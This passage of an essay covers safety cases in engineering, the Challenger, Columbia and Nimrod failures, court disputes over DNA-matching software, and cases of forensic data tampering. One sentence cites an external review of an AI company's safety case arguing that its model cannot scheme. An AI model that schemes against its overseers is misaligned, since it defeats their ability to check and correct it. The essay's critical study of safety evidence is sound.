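All this work produces many records, and somebody has to explain what they show together. The Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Stroud (2026) traces the idea to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1988 disaster on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. Operators of offshore platforms in Britain now have to show that they have identified the major hazards and reduced the risks to people as far as is reasonably practicable. Most regulated industries in Britain use safety cases.

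The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC*, a British manual for military aircraft, builds a safety case from claims, arguments and evidence. For a radiotherapy machine, a claim might be that the beam can never exceed a certain intensity, and the evidence might be tests of a mechanical interlock. The argument connecting them would be that the interlock limits the beam whatever the software does, so tests of the interlock are enough to support the claim.

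The next step is to look for reasons why the argument might fail, because otherwise the safety case contains only the evidence its authors went looking for. The interlock could jam, a technician could disconnect it, or the testers might have tried it only at low power. Each possibility needs an answer with its own evidence, or it has to stay in the safety case as an open risk.

The National Academies committee wanted all developers of critical software to make a case of this kind, which it called a dependability case. It considered software "guilty until proven innocent" and held that the developer has to convince the certifier or regulator. Developers would have to state exactly which properties they claim, to what degree and under what assumptions. They would also need evidence from both testing and analysis. Because the committee didn't prescribe any methods, developers would need enough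 expertise to choose suitable ones.

The committee wanted claims stated in numbers where possible. A railway might tolerate a wrong "stop" signal, which only delays trains, once in 10,000 hours, but a wrong "go" signal only once in 100 million hours. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 hours without a wrong "stop" would support the first claim with 95% confidence. The second would need 300 million hours, so most of its support has to come from analysis of the design. Such analysis is affordable only for small programs. The committee therefore advised developers to make each critical property depend on one small, simple component, or at most a few.

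As a rule of thumb, the committee wanted assessing a case to cost no more than a tenth as much as building it. It also warned that developers can rarely put together a good case after finishing the software, because by then much of the evidence is missing or expensive to recreate. This is a problem for software already in use. IEEE lets checkers reconstruct the missing documents, but a requirement based on the finished code is likely to describe what the code does, including its faults.

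### When engineers have to prove danger

In a conference call on the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the boosters, and cold made the rubber harder and slower to seal. The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and the forecast for the launch was about 26°F (−3°C). The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later questioned the people on the call.

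The evidence was thin and somewhat mixed. Soot had got past a seal on the coldest flight, but also on one launched at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, replied that far more had got through on the cold flight. When someone on the call asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. George Hardy of NASA was "appalled" at the recommendation, but said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company withdrew its objection, and *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board.

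Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to convince NASA that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that Thiokol could not have proved the seals would fail, because five of them held even on the fatal flight.

A calculation shows how unreasonable the demand was. The two boosters had six joints of this kind. If each seal had an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one would fail was 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Nobody would knowingly launch at those odds, yet the engineers could not have proved that any seal would fail. Under the normal burden of proof, the same lack of data would have stopped the launch, because nobody could show that the seals worked at 26°F.

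The participants followed NASA's formal process for certifying that a shuttle was ready. Since December 1982, NASA had classed the seals as parts that had no backup and could destroy the shuttle if they failed. After damage to a seal in 1985, it put a constraint on further launches, but a project manager waived it for six flights in a row. The Commission found no mention of the problem in several inches of readiness paperwork for *Challenger*'s last flight, and the senior officials who approved the launch did not know about the waivers.

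With *Columbia*, the burden shifted more slowly. The shuttle broke up in February 2003, after a piece of foam from its fuel tank had hit a wing during launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the design required the tank to shed no debris. But debris hit *Columbia* on its first flight, in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 of its heat-protection tiles. Engineers said they would have struggled to clear the shuttle to fly if they had known about the debris in advance.

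When a system fails a requirement, its developers should either fix it or show with new evidence that the requirement was stricter than necessary. NASA kept flying the shuttle with the requirement unmet. In effect, anyone who wanted to stop the flights would have had to show that debris would cause a disaster. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers and engineers were "clearly overconfident" before the accident, and thought they had deferred to cumbersome regulations instead of the fundamentals of safety.

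### Process is weak evidence of reliability

A team can follow every step of a standard and still write bad software. IEEE warns that following its standard does not automatically prevent deaths or other harm. The National Research Council thought the connection between a good process and a good product was too weak to count as evidence of dependability. A factory makes thousands of identical parts, so a sample reveals a lot about the rest, but developers rarely make the same program twice. The National Academies committee called claims of extraordinary dependability that rest on process alone "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible".

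Aviation software has an excellent record, and its developers follow a demanding standard. The committee suspected that much of the credit belonged to the industry's safety culture, including its attention to detail and aversion to risk, which the standard may help to create. If so, another industry that copied the standard's paperwork without the culture might gain much less. In a York thesis on software safety, Osborne finds that past attempts to improve practice seem to have been largely ineffective, possibly because they did not address the real obstacles.

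The objection is right about failure rates, because no amount of completed paperwork can establish a figure such as one failure in 10,000 runs. Unlike a failure rate, though, the records show which version the testers used, which cases they tried and which anomalies they left unresolved, and they help assessors estimate the probability of perfection.

The committee proposed judging the product directly. Under what it called a goal-based approach, developers state what the software must achieve, choose their own methods, and show that the result meets the goal. They still need process records for parts of the argument, for example to show that the software in use is the software that passed the tests. Methodologists and regulators seem to accept this approach only if someone competent reviews the argument, and the British experience with the Nimrod aircraft shows how badly that review can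 go.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel reached a hot pipe. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which the government published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009), and looked back on it in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The Nimrod's original manufacturers had spent four years preparing a safety case for it, which they finished the year before the fire, but few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew that the safety case existed.

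According to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. But the aircraft had repeatedly leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and nobody had taken the leaks as a warning. As with the Therac-20's fuses, the record looked clean only because people had stopped counting failures that did no harm.

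Haddon-Cave found this attitude in military safety cases generally. The people who wrote them tended to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe, so he called the safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies. Auditors checked whether the procedure had been followed and paid less attention to the quality of the argument. He also warned that the large diagrams engineers use to set out such arguments can give false comfort because of their complexity.

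This is strong evidence that a safety case can be worthless, but the Nimrod's case did list the risk that destroyed the aircraft. That risk was among the roughly 40% that had not been closed off or properly mitigated when officials signed off the case during a PowerPoint presentation. A sceptical reader could have found the unresolved hazard in the document and asked why nobody had dealt with it.

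Haddon-Cave considered safety cases invaluable but wanted to rename them "risk cases" and make them much shorter. They should argue that people have the risks under control and identify where they don't, since no system is absolutely safe. He also wanted the armed forces to write them in-house, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the aircraft. This is compatible with IEEE's preference for outsiders, because writing a case and checking it are different jobs. People who know the equipment are best placed to find its hazards, and someone with no stake in the answer should then look for flaws in the argument. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York whose work Haddon-Cave recommended, observed that the skills needed to check a case are too often missing.

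Outside review can help with confirmation bias. For instance, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues raised substantive new concerns about a case that an AI company had written for its own system, in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*. But that is one example, and there is little good evidence on how well safety cases work in general. *Safety Cases*, by Ibrahim Habli and colleagues, lists basic unanswered questions, such as how far the method meets the needs of the people who use it, and what kind of study could measure that. Accident reports can't show how well safety cases work overall, because hazards caught in time through a safety case don't lead to public inquiries.

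## The dispute over what DNA-matching software has been shown to do

Developers and laboratories have tested DNA-matching software extensively, but people disagree about whether their tests are the right kind. Developers and most American courts consider a program reliable if it gives good answers on mixtures made from known people's DNA. Many software engineers also want independent verification and validation, which IEEE-USA argued for in its 2021 letter to NIST.

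Much of the argument concerns STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor in the United States. Government forensic scientists in New Zealand and South Australia developed it, and at least 120 American laboratories use it. *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (Lemieux, 2025) summarised the testimony of twelve experts in a murder case where the defence wanted STRmix's results excluded. John Buckleton, who helped create the program, and Michael Coble, an early American user, testified that repeated tests on known mixtures are the best way to measure its error rate and find mistakes in its code. The defence's software engineers replied that such tests cover only a tiny part of what the program may encounter. Nathaniel Adams, who also testified for Anderson, said that STRmix came closer to meeting IEEE 1012 than any other program of its kind, but still didn't meet it.

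NIST's review of DNA mixtures has not ended the dispute. According to Bove, both the 2021 draft and the final version of December 2024 noted a lack of public data for an "external and independent assessment" of DNA-matching software. The draft also raised the concern that there were no accepted criteria for complex mixtures with little DNA, but NIST removed that concern from the final version.

### Why a wrong ratio is hard to recognise

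No DNA mixture has a single true likelihood ratio. The result depends on the DNA and on judgments about which competent scientists can disagree: how many people contributed, how common each allele is in the population, and how the program should model the heights of the signals.

Small disagreements can have large effects. In the earlier example with four alleles, raising the frequency of each allele from 10% to 12% lowers the ratio at one locus from about 8.3 to about 5.8. Over fourteen such loci, the combined ratio falls from about 8 trillion to about 47 billion, a factor of 165. A programming mistake could change the result by the same factor, and nobody could detect the mistake from the number alone.

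Tests on known mixtures can miss such a mistake if the testers only check whether contributors get likelihood ratios above 1 and everyone else gets ratios below 1. Suppose a fault multiplied every ratio above 1 by 1,000. Everyone would stay on the same side of 1, so the testers would count the same number of errors.

A better test also looks at how large the wrong ratios are. Take all the possible observations for which the ratio is at least x. For each of them, the probability under the defence's proposition is at most 1/x times the probability under the prosecution's. Added together, the probabilities under the prosecution's proposition cannot exceed 1, so:

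P(LR ≥ x | Hd) ≤ 1/x

If a program's ratios are correct, at most one in a million people who did not contribute to the mixture should score a million or more. With the fault above, anyone who should have scored 1,000 would score a million, and as many as one non-contributor in a thousand might score that high. Testers who made enough comparisons and recorded the size of each ratio would probably notice. But a million comparisons can check this rule only for ratios up to a few hundred thousand. Buckleton testified that STRmix had been tested in 9 billion comparisons with non-contributors. That is enough to check ratios up to a few billion, but laboratories often report larger ones.

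People can also check the arithmetic, because STRmix writes out the steps of its calculations. Steven Myers, a criminologist at the California Department of Justice, repeated them in Excel and found three coding errors. Lemieux concluded that people can check every output independently, although it takes time. That is a good answer to the claim that nobody can check the program, but a spreadsheet that uses the program's own formulas shows only whether the program follows them. To check whether the formulas describe real mixtures correctly, testers do need known samples.

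In *Caneiro*, even an experienced user was unsure what to make of a surprising number. Danielle Reed, an analyst at the private laboratory Bode Technology who had used STRmix thousands of times, had excluded one man from a sample by looking at his profile, without running it through the program. During cross-examination, the defence lawyer Christopher Godin ran the comparison on a laptop and got a ratio of 9,730 in favour of the man having contributed. Reed said she was "freaking out" because she thought she might have made a mistake that her reviewer had missed. After a break, she explained that one of the signals was too uncertain to justify excluding anyone at that locus, and that the laboratory had since changed its rules. The number was below Bode's threshold for reporting, and Lemieux still found her credible. But the question came up only because a lawyer trained in STRmix raised it,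 and Reed could not learn from the program whether her original judgement or the new ratio was wrong.

### The figures in *Anderson*

The government presented 42 validation studies of TrueAllele in *Anderson*, eight of which had passed peer review. One of the eight dealt with mixtures of up to ten people. Perlin had helped write seven of the eight, but Bove thought it more important that the reviewers were independent and anonymous. Their independence helps, but reviewers usually judge a paper without running the program or reading its code. Paul Martin, a computer scientist, testified for the defence in *Caneiro* that publishing a model shows nothing about how well programmers have implemented it.

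The Virginia study found a false-positive rate of 0.005%, which would be about 50 false matches in its million comparisons. Perlin estimated that people who interpret DNA by hand make errors in 2% to 6% of comparisons. The Virginia figure is the most useful error rate in the case, but it is an average from comparing that study's mixtures with random profiles. The rate could be higher for a swab with more contributors or less DNA, or if a suspect's brother had touched the gun, since brothers share many alleles.

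Bove reported that Perlin had estimated his other figure, one in 146 trillion, from the strength of Anderson's likelihood ratio. It cannot have come from counting, because the 3/n rule would require about 440 trillion comparisons without an error, equivalent to comparing everyone alive with some 55,000 different mixtures. If a ratio of 11.5 trillion is correct, the inequality above guarantees that at most one unrelated person in 11.5 trillion would score as high, and a more detailed calculation can produce a smaller number. The Virginia study found fewer false positives at higher ratios, as one would expect if the program works, but a million comparisons cannot show that this trend continues for ratios in the trillions.

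The reported results make the comparison with other programs look weaker. Bove wrote that five unaffiliated programs had each produced a ratio "similar" to TrueAllele's. Cybergenetics' own table of results runs from 1,710 to 17.2 trillion, so the highest is about 10 billion times the lowest. The results are similar in that they all support the claim that Anderson's DNA was on the gun. But if, before the test, 1,000 other people were each as likely as Anderson to have left the DNA, a ratio of 1,710 would raise the probability that it was his to about 63%, while 17.2 trillion would make it practically certain.

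This wide range does not prove that any of the programs is faulty, because some programs of this kind use the signal heights much less than others, and a program that uses less information should usually give a less extreme answer. The comparison is fair evidence that TrueAllele got the direction of the evidence right, but it does little to support the figure of 11.5 trillion.

Adams and Jeanna Matthews also said that computer scientists and software engineers did not generally accept TrueAllele. Bove held that their acceptance was not required, because the relevant community was forensic DNA identification. He worried that the defence's argument had no obvious limit, since almost every science now uses software. He also cited an earlier case in which his court had allowed an expert to testify although a critic said the expert's field had no measurable standards, and reasoned that a dispute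 about whether TrueAllele should meet extra standards couldn't keep this evidence out either.

This reasoning may be legally sound, but it doesn't answer the engineers' question. General acceptance among DNA analysts is good evidence that the method makes sense to people who know DNA. But few of them have seen the code, so their acceptance is weak evidence that the program carries out the method correctly. Bove had better grounds for dismissing the argument about average error rates as "defense speculation". The defence could have made a stronger argument by asking how large an error the 42 studies in the government's evidence would have detected.

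### What the source code can reveal

Anderson's lawyer wanted to see TrueAllele's source code, the instructions its programmers wrote for the computer. Bove refused, agreeing with Brann. The defence already had a description of the algorithm and a log of changes to the code, including bug fixes. The government had also offered it the use of a computer running TrueAllele, with the profiles from the case and about 27,000 others. Bove thought this was enough for the defence to test the program, and called the request a "fishing expedition". In his view, source code merely puts the algorithm into a form that a computer can use.

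Programmers can make mistakes at that step, and verification is meant to find them. Access to a working copy of the software is valuable, and may help more than the code in finding common errors. But by the 3/n rule, even 27,000 independent tests without an error would not rule out an error rate of one in 9,000 runs. Reading the code can reveal a fault that only a rare combination of inputs would trigger.

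Examining the code can also reveal changes that the developer has not mentioned. In *United States v. Johnson*, Adams examined the code of the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a program used by New York City's medical examiner. According to the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender's submission in *Caneiro*, he found an undisclosed change that made FST behave differently than its original validation study would suggest. The study was therefore no longer good evidence for the program in use. A change log would not have revealed the change unless someone had recorded it there.

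According to Patterson Belknap's *Second Circuit OKs Use of Now-Defunct DNA Testing Method*, New York later stopped using FST for a different stated reason, which was that FST did not meet the requirements of the FBI's national DNA database. A federal appeals court still upheld the use of FST evidence against the defendant Dean Jones.

STRmix's developers have been more open about their program's errors, which they call "miscodes". Buckleton testified that they publish all of them, that those found so far were minor, and that he knew of none that had affected a criminal proceeding. The best-known one came to light in Queensland, Australia. According to a 2015 newspaper report quoted by the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender, it affected 60 criminal cases, and the authorities had to issue new likelihood ratios in 24. STRmix's developers replied in 2021 that the changes were minor, that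 they affected only some of the 60 cases, and that the laboratory had made each correction before the case was heard.

If that reply is accurate, the miscode did not cause a wrongful conviction. But the episode shows that a fault can get through the developers' tests and reach real cases. It also suggests that people will find and correct some of these faults, and that they are more likely to do so when outsiders can report what they see. The developers' record on outside review is mixed. After Adams testified about STRmix's code in an earlier case, a lawyer for STRmix threatened to sue him for disclosing confidential information. The two sides settled without a lawsuit, but the threat may discourage the next reviewer from reporting a fault.

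In *State v. Pickett* (2021), another case about TrueAllele, a New Jersey appeals court took a different view from Bove's. It ordered the prosecution to give the defence access to the source code and development documents, under conditions that protected the company's secrets. The court reasoned that defendants need this access to investigate the program's reliability and prepare a proper cross-examination. It also treated computer science as a relevant field alongside forensic DNA analysis.

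### What access produced in *Caneiro*

Paul Caneiro was charged with murdering his brother, his brother's wife and their two children in November 2018. Bode used STRmix on thirteen items from the case, and the New Jersey State Police used a later version on two samples. The defence examined the code of both versions under court orders that kept it confidential, so the case shows what a defendant can learn from access to the code.

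The two code reviews established little. Adams had three days with the earlier version but could not build a working program from the code, partly because he lacked a licence file, so he couldn't confirm that it was the program Bode had used. Lemieux blamed him for not asking STRmix's developers for more help, either during those three days or in the eight months before he finished his report. Martin reviewed both versions but said that he had "surfed" across the code and had not been hunting for bugs. Neither Adams nor Martin found a fault that made a result wrong.

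A brief review that finds nothing should change people's minds only slightly, because it may well have missed a fault. The defence made a similar point, and argued that reading code for a court case is no substitute for independent verification and validation. Coble's committee at the International Society for Forensic Genetics did not think that examining the code helped courts establish facts either. It disagreed with the defence about what should replace a short review, and preferred thorough testing, though it said that developers should provide the code if a court asks for it.

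Martin did notice one relevant difference between the versions. The one Bode used lacked SafeMath, a function in the later version that guards against numbers too large for the space the computer has set aside for them. This kind of error destroyed Ariane 5, and Martin thought independent checkers would have caught the omission. But there was no evidence that the omission had ever affected a result, and he considered both versions professional and well written.

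The defence mainly argued that STRmix is safety-critical and cannot be reliable without independent verification and validation. The defence added that the developers and their associates had written most of the published research, and that nobody had established error rates for all the types of sample that laboratories use it on. The prosecution pointed out that 84 American laboratories had validated STRmix for their own use, that many courts had admitted its results, and that the defence's experts had looked at the code and found no bugs. In its written submission, the State of New Jersey (2025) noted that laboratories there had used STRmix since 2017 without a formal challenge to its admissibility.

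Lemieux denied the motion to exclude the evidence on 6 March 2025. He found no sign that anyone regulated STRmix as a safety-critical system, and he considered IEEE 1012 voluntary. He also distinguished DNA software from brakes and radiation machines, because a jury considers its output before anyone goes to prison. He gave weight instead to the standards that DNA laboratories already follow, which call for tests on known samples, documentation for each version, and disclosure of errors.

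His strongest evidence was the amount of testing. One study combined results from 31 laboratories, which had made 2,825 mixtures of DNA from three to six people and compared them with about 20 million non-contributors. The laboratories used different people's DNA in different proportions, so their tests did not simply repeat one another. A 2023 list contained about 120 peer-reviewed articles on STRmix and related subjects. At least one of STRmix's three main developers had co-written 95 of them, and the rest were written without them. Together, the tests and articles are good evidence that STRmix seldom gives strong support to the wrong person on the kinds of mixture that the laboratories tested.

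Lemieux was less convincing when he wrote that verification "has nothing to do with the reliable functionality of a program". Verification can reveal faults before a test happens to trigger them. He also wrote that tests on known samples had revealed every known coding error in STRmix, but a few pages earlier he had described how Myers found three by recalculating the results. Even if Myers used known samples, the recalculation exposed the errors, not the knowledge of whose DNA the samples contained.

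The two sides also disagreed about whether STRmix's testers were independent. Buckleton said they were, because the testers and programmers worked in separate teams and the government set their salaries. But the testers worked for the New Zealand institute that had helped create STRmix, so they did not meet IEEE's definition of independence. Buckleton was willing to treat the program as if it belonged between levels 3 and 4 of IEEE's scheme. Lemieux held that a developer who voluntarily adopts a higher standard does not raise the standard that courts apply.

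In 2026, a jury convicted Caneiro of all four murders, Court TV reported. The verdict does not help validate STRmix, because the jurors heard other evidence and did not have to decide whether the program was reliable in general.

### When a sample goes beyond the tests

American courts usually admit this evidence. STRmix's website quotes a federal judge in New York who wrote that courts had "overwhelmingly admitted" testimony based on the program. One judge excluded it in *United States v. Gissantaner*, where police had found a pistol with three people's DNA on it in a chest at Daniel Gissantaner's home. According to Midpage's *United States v. Daniel Gissantaner*, the laboratory matched him to the person who had left about 7% of the DNA, the equivalent of eight or nine cells. STRmix gave a ratio of 49 million. The trial judge appointed two experts before excluding the result, but a federal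 appeals court reversed that decision in 2021, holding that STRmix was generally reliable and that complaints about whether the tests were adequate should normally be raised in cross-examination.

Some judges have since looked more closely at whether the tests covered the kind of sample in the case. In *State of Minnesota vs. Exavier Lloyd Porter*, a case about a shooting, the state laboratory concluded that DNA from five people was on a pistol. It reported that the mixture was more than 100 billion times as probable if Porter was one of them as if he was not. Judge King excluded the result because the laboratory had not shown that it could interpret a mixture this complex.

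One locus on the pistol showed ten different alleles. Five people can produce ten only if each has two different alleles and no two people share one. Otherwise, there were at least six contributors, or one of the signals was an artefact of the copying process. The five-person mixtures in the laboratory's validation study had no more than nine alleles at any locus. The laboratory had not validated any six-person mixtures, and its rules did not allow analysts to interpret them. In the same study, every five-person mixture had looked more like a four-person one, so a six-person mixture might well look like a five-person one.

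The analyst wrote only "mix of 5" with "high stutter" in her notes (stutter is a common artefact). She did not testify, and King would not accept another scientist's explanation of how she might have reached that number. King compared the laboratory's accreditation to restaurant hygiene rules, which protect customers from food poisoning but do not guarantee a good meal.

King also excluded a simpler sample from the gun's magazine, which contained DNA from about 26 cells. DNA can move from one object to another, and the analyst could not say when or how Porter's got onto the magazine, so the jury might have given a ratio above 100 billion far more weight than it deserved. This objection had little to do with the software. She first ruled in July 2024 and gave her reasons in a 2025 memorandum, according to Forensic Resources' *State v. Porter Memorandum and Order (MN 2025)*.

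A federal judge in New York excluded STRmix-style likelihood-ratio evidence in *United States v. Johnston* in March 2025, for partly similar reasons.

The DNA came from a comforter that six biological relatives had used, and relatives are hard to tell apart in a mixture because they share so many alleles. According to a brief by defence lawyers' groups (Hausman, Pollock and colleagues, *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*), the judge found gaps in the laboratory's capabilities and found that the government had not given the laboratory facts it needed. She also considered the result irrelevant, since nobody disputed that Johnston's DNA was on his own comforter. The government has appealed.

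Neither ruling required independent verification and validation. Both judges accepted that tests on known mixtures can support a result, but they wanted the test mixtures to resemble the evidence. A laboratory can meet that condition before the dispute over IEEE 1012 is settled. For example, before it reports a likelihood ratio for a five-person mixture with ten alleles at one locus, it can prepare several such mixtures, along with some six-person mixtures, and test whether its analysts can distinguish five contributors from six.

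## Where an analyst can alter a result, and how past alterations were found

Tests on known mixtures, however well they match the evidence, cannot show that the data in a real case are genuine. Somebody could always have manipulated a result, so it is more useful to ask who could change what, at which stage and with what access, and which later check would reveal the change. A laboratory can answer this for each step of its own process. If it cannot name a check for some alteration, its probability of detecting that alteration is close to zero.

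### Four stages

| Stage | Who has access | What they could do | What might show it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Evidence clerks, analysts | Swap it, dilute it, contaminate it, or never test it | A new test on a portion that they never handled |
| Data | Analysts, reviewers, system administrators | Delete a value, type in another, or keep the better of two runs | A comparison with the measuring instrument's own file |
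| Software | Analysts who run it, administrators who install it | Use a different version, setting or threshold | A second run by someone else from the recorded version and settings |
| Output | Whoever writes, reviews or sends the report | Edit a number or leave out a result | A comparison of the report with the program's output for every run |

Each check in the last column compares two things and works only if the alteration affected just one of them. Suppose an analyst swaps a swab before extracting the DNA. Every later check passes, because the instrument correctly measures the wrong person's DNA, the data file matches the instrument, a second run of the software gives the same ratio, and the report agrees with the output. To find the swap, somebody has to test material from before it happened, such as an untouched half of the original swab.

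The second column is often longer than a laboratory expects. Administrators can usually change records that they have no reason to touch. In the British Post Office's Horizon system, the supplier's engineers could alter a branch's accounts remotely. The last two stages are also difficult because an improper choice of threshold, or of what to report, may look exactly like a proper one.

### Samples: Annie Dookhan

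Annie Dookhan worked from 2003 to 2012 as a chemist at a state laboratory in Boston that identified drugs seized by the police. Two chemists tested each sample. The first did simple tests, such as adding a chemical that changes colour, and prepared a small vial of the sample for the second. The second chemist ran it through an instrument that identifies a substance by the masses of its fragments. If the two results disagreed, the sample went back to the first chemist.

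Dookhan admitted to investigators that she had identified many samples by sight, a practice chemists call "dry labbing". When the instrument's result didn't match her identification, she sometimes added a known drug to the vial so that the next run would match. She said she had turned a negative sample into a positive one a few times. The second chemist's test was a good check on honest mistakes but not on this tampering, because the instrument, which worked properly throughout, tested whatever Dookhan had put in the vial.

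She reported more than 500 samples a month, while her colleagues typically managed between 50 and 150. Some of them noticed they hardly ever saw her at a microscope, and told their supervisors. In 2010 a supervisor audited her paperwork and found nothing wrong, but he didn't retest any samples, and a chemist who invents results can still produce consistent paperwork.

In June 2011, staff noticed that an analyst had taken 90 samples from the evidence store without signing them out. She forged a colleague's initials in the log to hide the missing entries. Managers stopped her from testing, but the full story came out only in the summer of 2012, when the state police took over the laboratory and interviewed the staff. She confessed that August, pleaded guilty in 2013 and received a sentence of three to five years.

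She said she had dry labbed for two or three years. Nobody could establish which results were affected, so in 2017 the state's highest court dismissed more than 21,000 drug cases. Many of the samples probably were illegal drugs, since police usually have a reason to seize white powder, but there was no longer a reliable way to tell which.

*Mitigating Risk in the Forensic Drug Chemistry Laboratory* (Samms, McClain and Kahn, 2014) lists six risk factors found in laboratories with incidents of this kind. These include chances to forge initials, analyses that nobody can confirm took place, exceptionally high output that nobody verifies, and supervisors who respond weakly to a warning. The paper also advises laboratories to restrict access to pure reference drugs, because a chemist can use them to spike a sample. Dookhan's case fits the list closely. But because the list is drawn from laboratories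 where something went wrong, we can't tell from it how many honest chemists are also unusually fast. High output is therefore a reason to retest someone's samples, but not much evidence of guilt by itself.

### Data: Yvonne Woods

Yvonne "Missy" Woods worked for 29 years at the Colorado Bureau of Investigation (CBI), where colleagues knew her as a high producer who took on complex and cold cases. The bureau's internal affairs report, *Report of Investigation* (Hassenstab, 2024), describes what she changed.

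Before analysts copy the DNA in a sample, they measure how much human DNA it contains and how much of that is male. For each measurement, the instrument gives an amount and a "cycle threshold", the number of rounds of copying needed to detect the DNA, and it cannot give one without the other. Each batch also includes reagent blanks, tubes that contain the chemicals but no sample. If DNA turns up in a blank, the batch may be contaminated, and the analyst has to find the source. This happens a couple of times a month and means extra work.

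The instrument exports its measurements as a spreadsheet, and the analyst presses a button to import them into the case file. Anyone who opened the spreadsheet before the import could change the values. Woods deleted values from blanks or replaced them with much smaller ones, so a batch with possible contamination looked clean. In some batches, she measured everything again and left out the first run. According to ABC News' *Former Colorado crime analyst gets 10-year prison sentence for manipulating DNA data* (2026), an arrest affidavit alleges that she told investigators she had changed data to finish cases faster.

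All the cases in a batch depend on the same blanks, so a few edits can affect many cases. By January 2024, reviewers had found 224 anomalies, dating from 2008 to 2023, that affected 652 cases. Forensic Magazine's *Over 1,000 Cases Impacted by Misconduct from Former CBI Forensic Scientist* later reported 1,003 affected cases, and IBTimes UK's *Who Is Yvonne 'Missy' Woods?* (2026) reported 1,045.

The laboratory had several chances to stop Woods. A colleague questioned her testing in 2014. In July 2018, a technical reviewer took the data for one batch directly from the instrument, compared them with Woods's notes and saw that values were missing. According to notes from the time, Woods had noticed DNA in a blank and deleted the values because she didn't want to go back and process it. Managers took her off casework, but she had returned by November. When a quality manager reviewed the incident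 in 2021, a supervisor confirmed that nothing similar had happened since. In April 2023, assessors visited the laboratory and renewed its accreditation.

Five months later, an intern was copying old measurements for a research project on swabs from sexual assault kits. One sample from 2018 had a cycle threshold for male DNA but no amount. She thought this was odd and told a supervisor.

The reviewers then searched for other impossible gaps and, where they still could, compared Woods's files with the instruments' originals. In November 2023, they knew of 153 cases with deleted values in the blanks and 17 with altered values. By February 2024, the number of cases with deletions was still 153, but the number with alterations had grown to 443. Anyone who looked for empty cells could see the deletions, but an altered number looked like any other, and a member of the review team told Hassenstab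 that ordinary technical review could not have detected it. If Woods had always typed in a plausible value instead of leaving cells empty, the intern would not have noticed anything wrong.

The 443 is a minimum because even the comparison with the originals was incomplete. Staff had been deleting old files from the instruments during quarterly maintenance, and there was no backup.

Denver7's *Former CBI scientist accused of manipulating data in 652 cases* reports that the bureau said its review did not find that Woods had falsified matches or fabricated profiles. That would be the worst kind of misconduct, but hidden contamination can also make a person's DNA appear where it never was. JURIST's *Former Colorado DNA analyst pleads guilty in evidence-tampering scandal* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, she manipulated data in more than 30 sexual assault cases and reported no male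 DNA when the samples needed more analysis. This kind of error can be serious too, because police who receive such a report may stop looking for a suspect.

Woods pleaded guilty in June 2026 to perjury, forgery, attempting to influence a public servant and cybercrime, and prosecutors dropped dozens of other counts. On 8 September, a judge sentenced her to 10 years in prison. At least one murder conviction, Michael Clark's, has been overturned because of her work, and prosecutors intend to retry him. In January 2027, the Colorado Supreme Court will consider whether a judge was right to dismiss a case that began with her analysis, according to Focal News' *Colorado Supreme Court to weigh Weld County DNA dismissal* (2026). CBS News' *ACLU alleges years-long cover-up in Colorado DNA scandal* reported that the American Civil Liberties Union alleges the bureau covered up the problem for years.

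### Data: Randox Testing Services

Randox Testing Services measured drugs in blood and other samples for police forces across Britain. A company spokesperson, quoted in Police Professional's *First case dropped in RTS manipulation scandal*, said the investigation there centred on the manipulation of "quality control data, which supports test results". Toxicologists run samples with a known drug content alongside the real ones, and if the results for the known samples are wrong, the real results are unreliable too. Somebody who alters the control data can make a doubtful result look sound without changing any real measurement. The alleged method therefore resembled Woods's treatment of the blanks.

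The affair began in January 2017, when somebody raised a concern about the data in one drug-driving case, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *Coordinated police operation underway to retest manipulated forensic tests*. An internal investigation then found irregularities. Randox says in its *Response to Greater Manchester Police Decision* that its own whistleblowing alerted the authorities, and that the alleged manipulation started at another firm, Trimega Laboratories, and came to Randox later. It is therefore unclear how long the alleged manipulation went on, though all of it took place before 2017.

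Early fears concerned 484 test results. By December 2018, more than 10,500 cases in 42 police force areas were possibly affected, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *National operation to retest manipulated forensic samples continues* (2018). About three quarters were road traffic offences such as drug driving, and the rest included violent crimes, sexual offences and unexplained deaths.

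No court has established what happened. Greater Manchester Police investigated for seven years and in November 2024 dropped the case against all seven suspects, citing the volume of material and a lack of money to analyse it. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Regulator's notification 07-2024* (2024) says that the regulator had no legal power to investigate or take enforcement action when the affair began. It gained those powers in 2022. A retest can correct an individual result if enough of the sample is left, but it doesn't show who changed the control data or how they got past the company's reviewers.

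### Samples and data: the Russian anti-doping laboratories

At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, officials divided each athlete's urine between two bottles, one for the first test and one in case of a dispute. The Swiss manufacturer, Berlinger, sold them as tamper-evident, meaning that a later check should detect any alteration. A toothed ring let the cap turn only one way, so laboratory staff had to break the cap to open the bottle.

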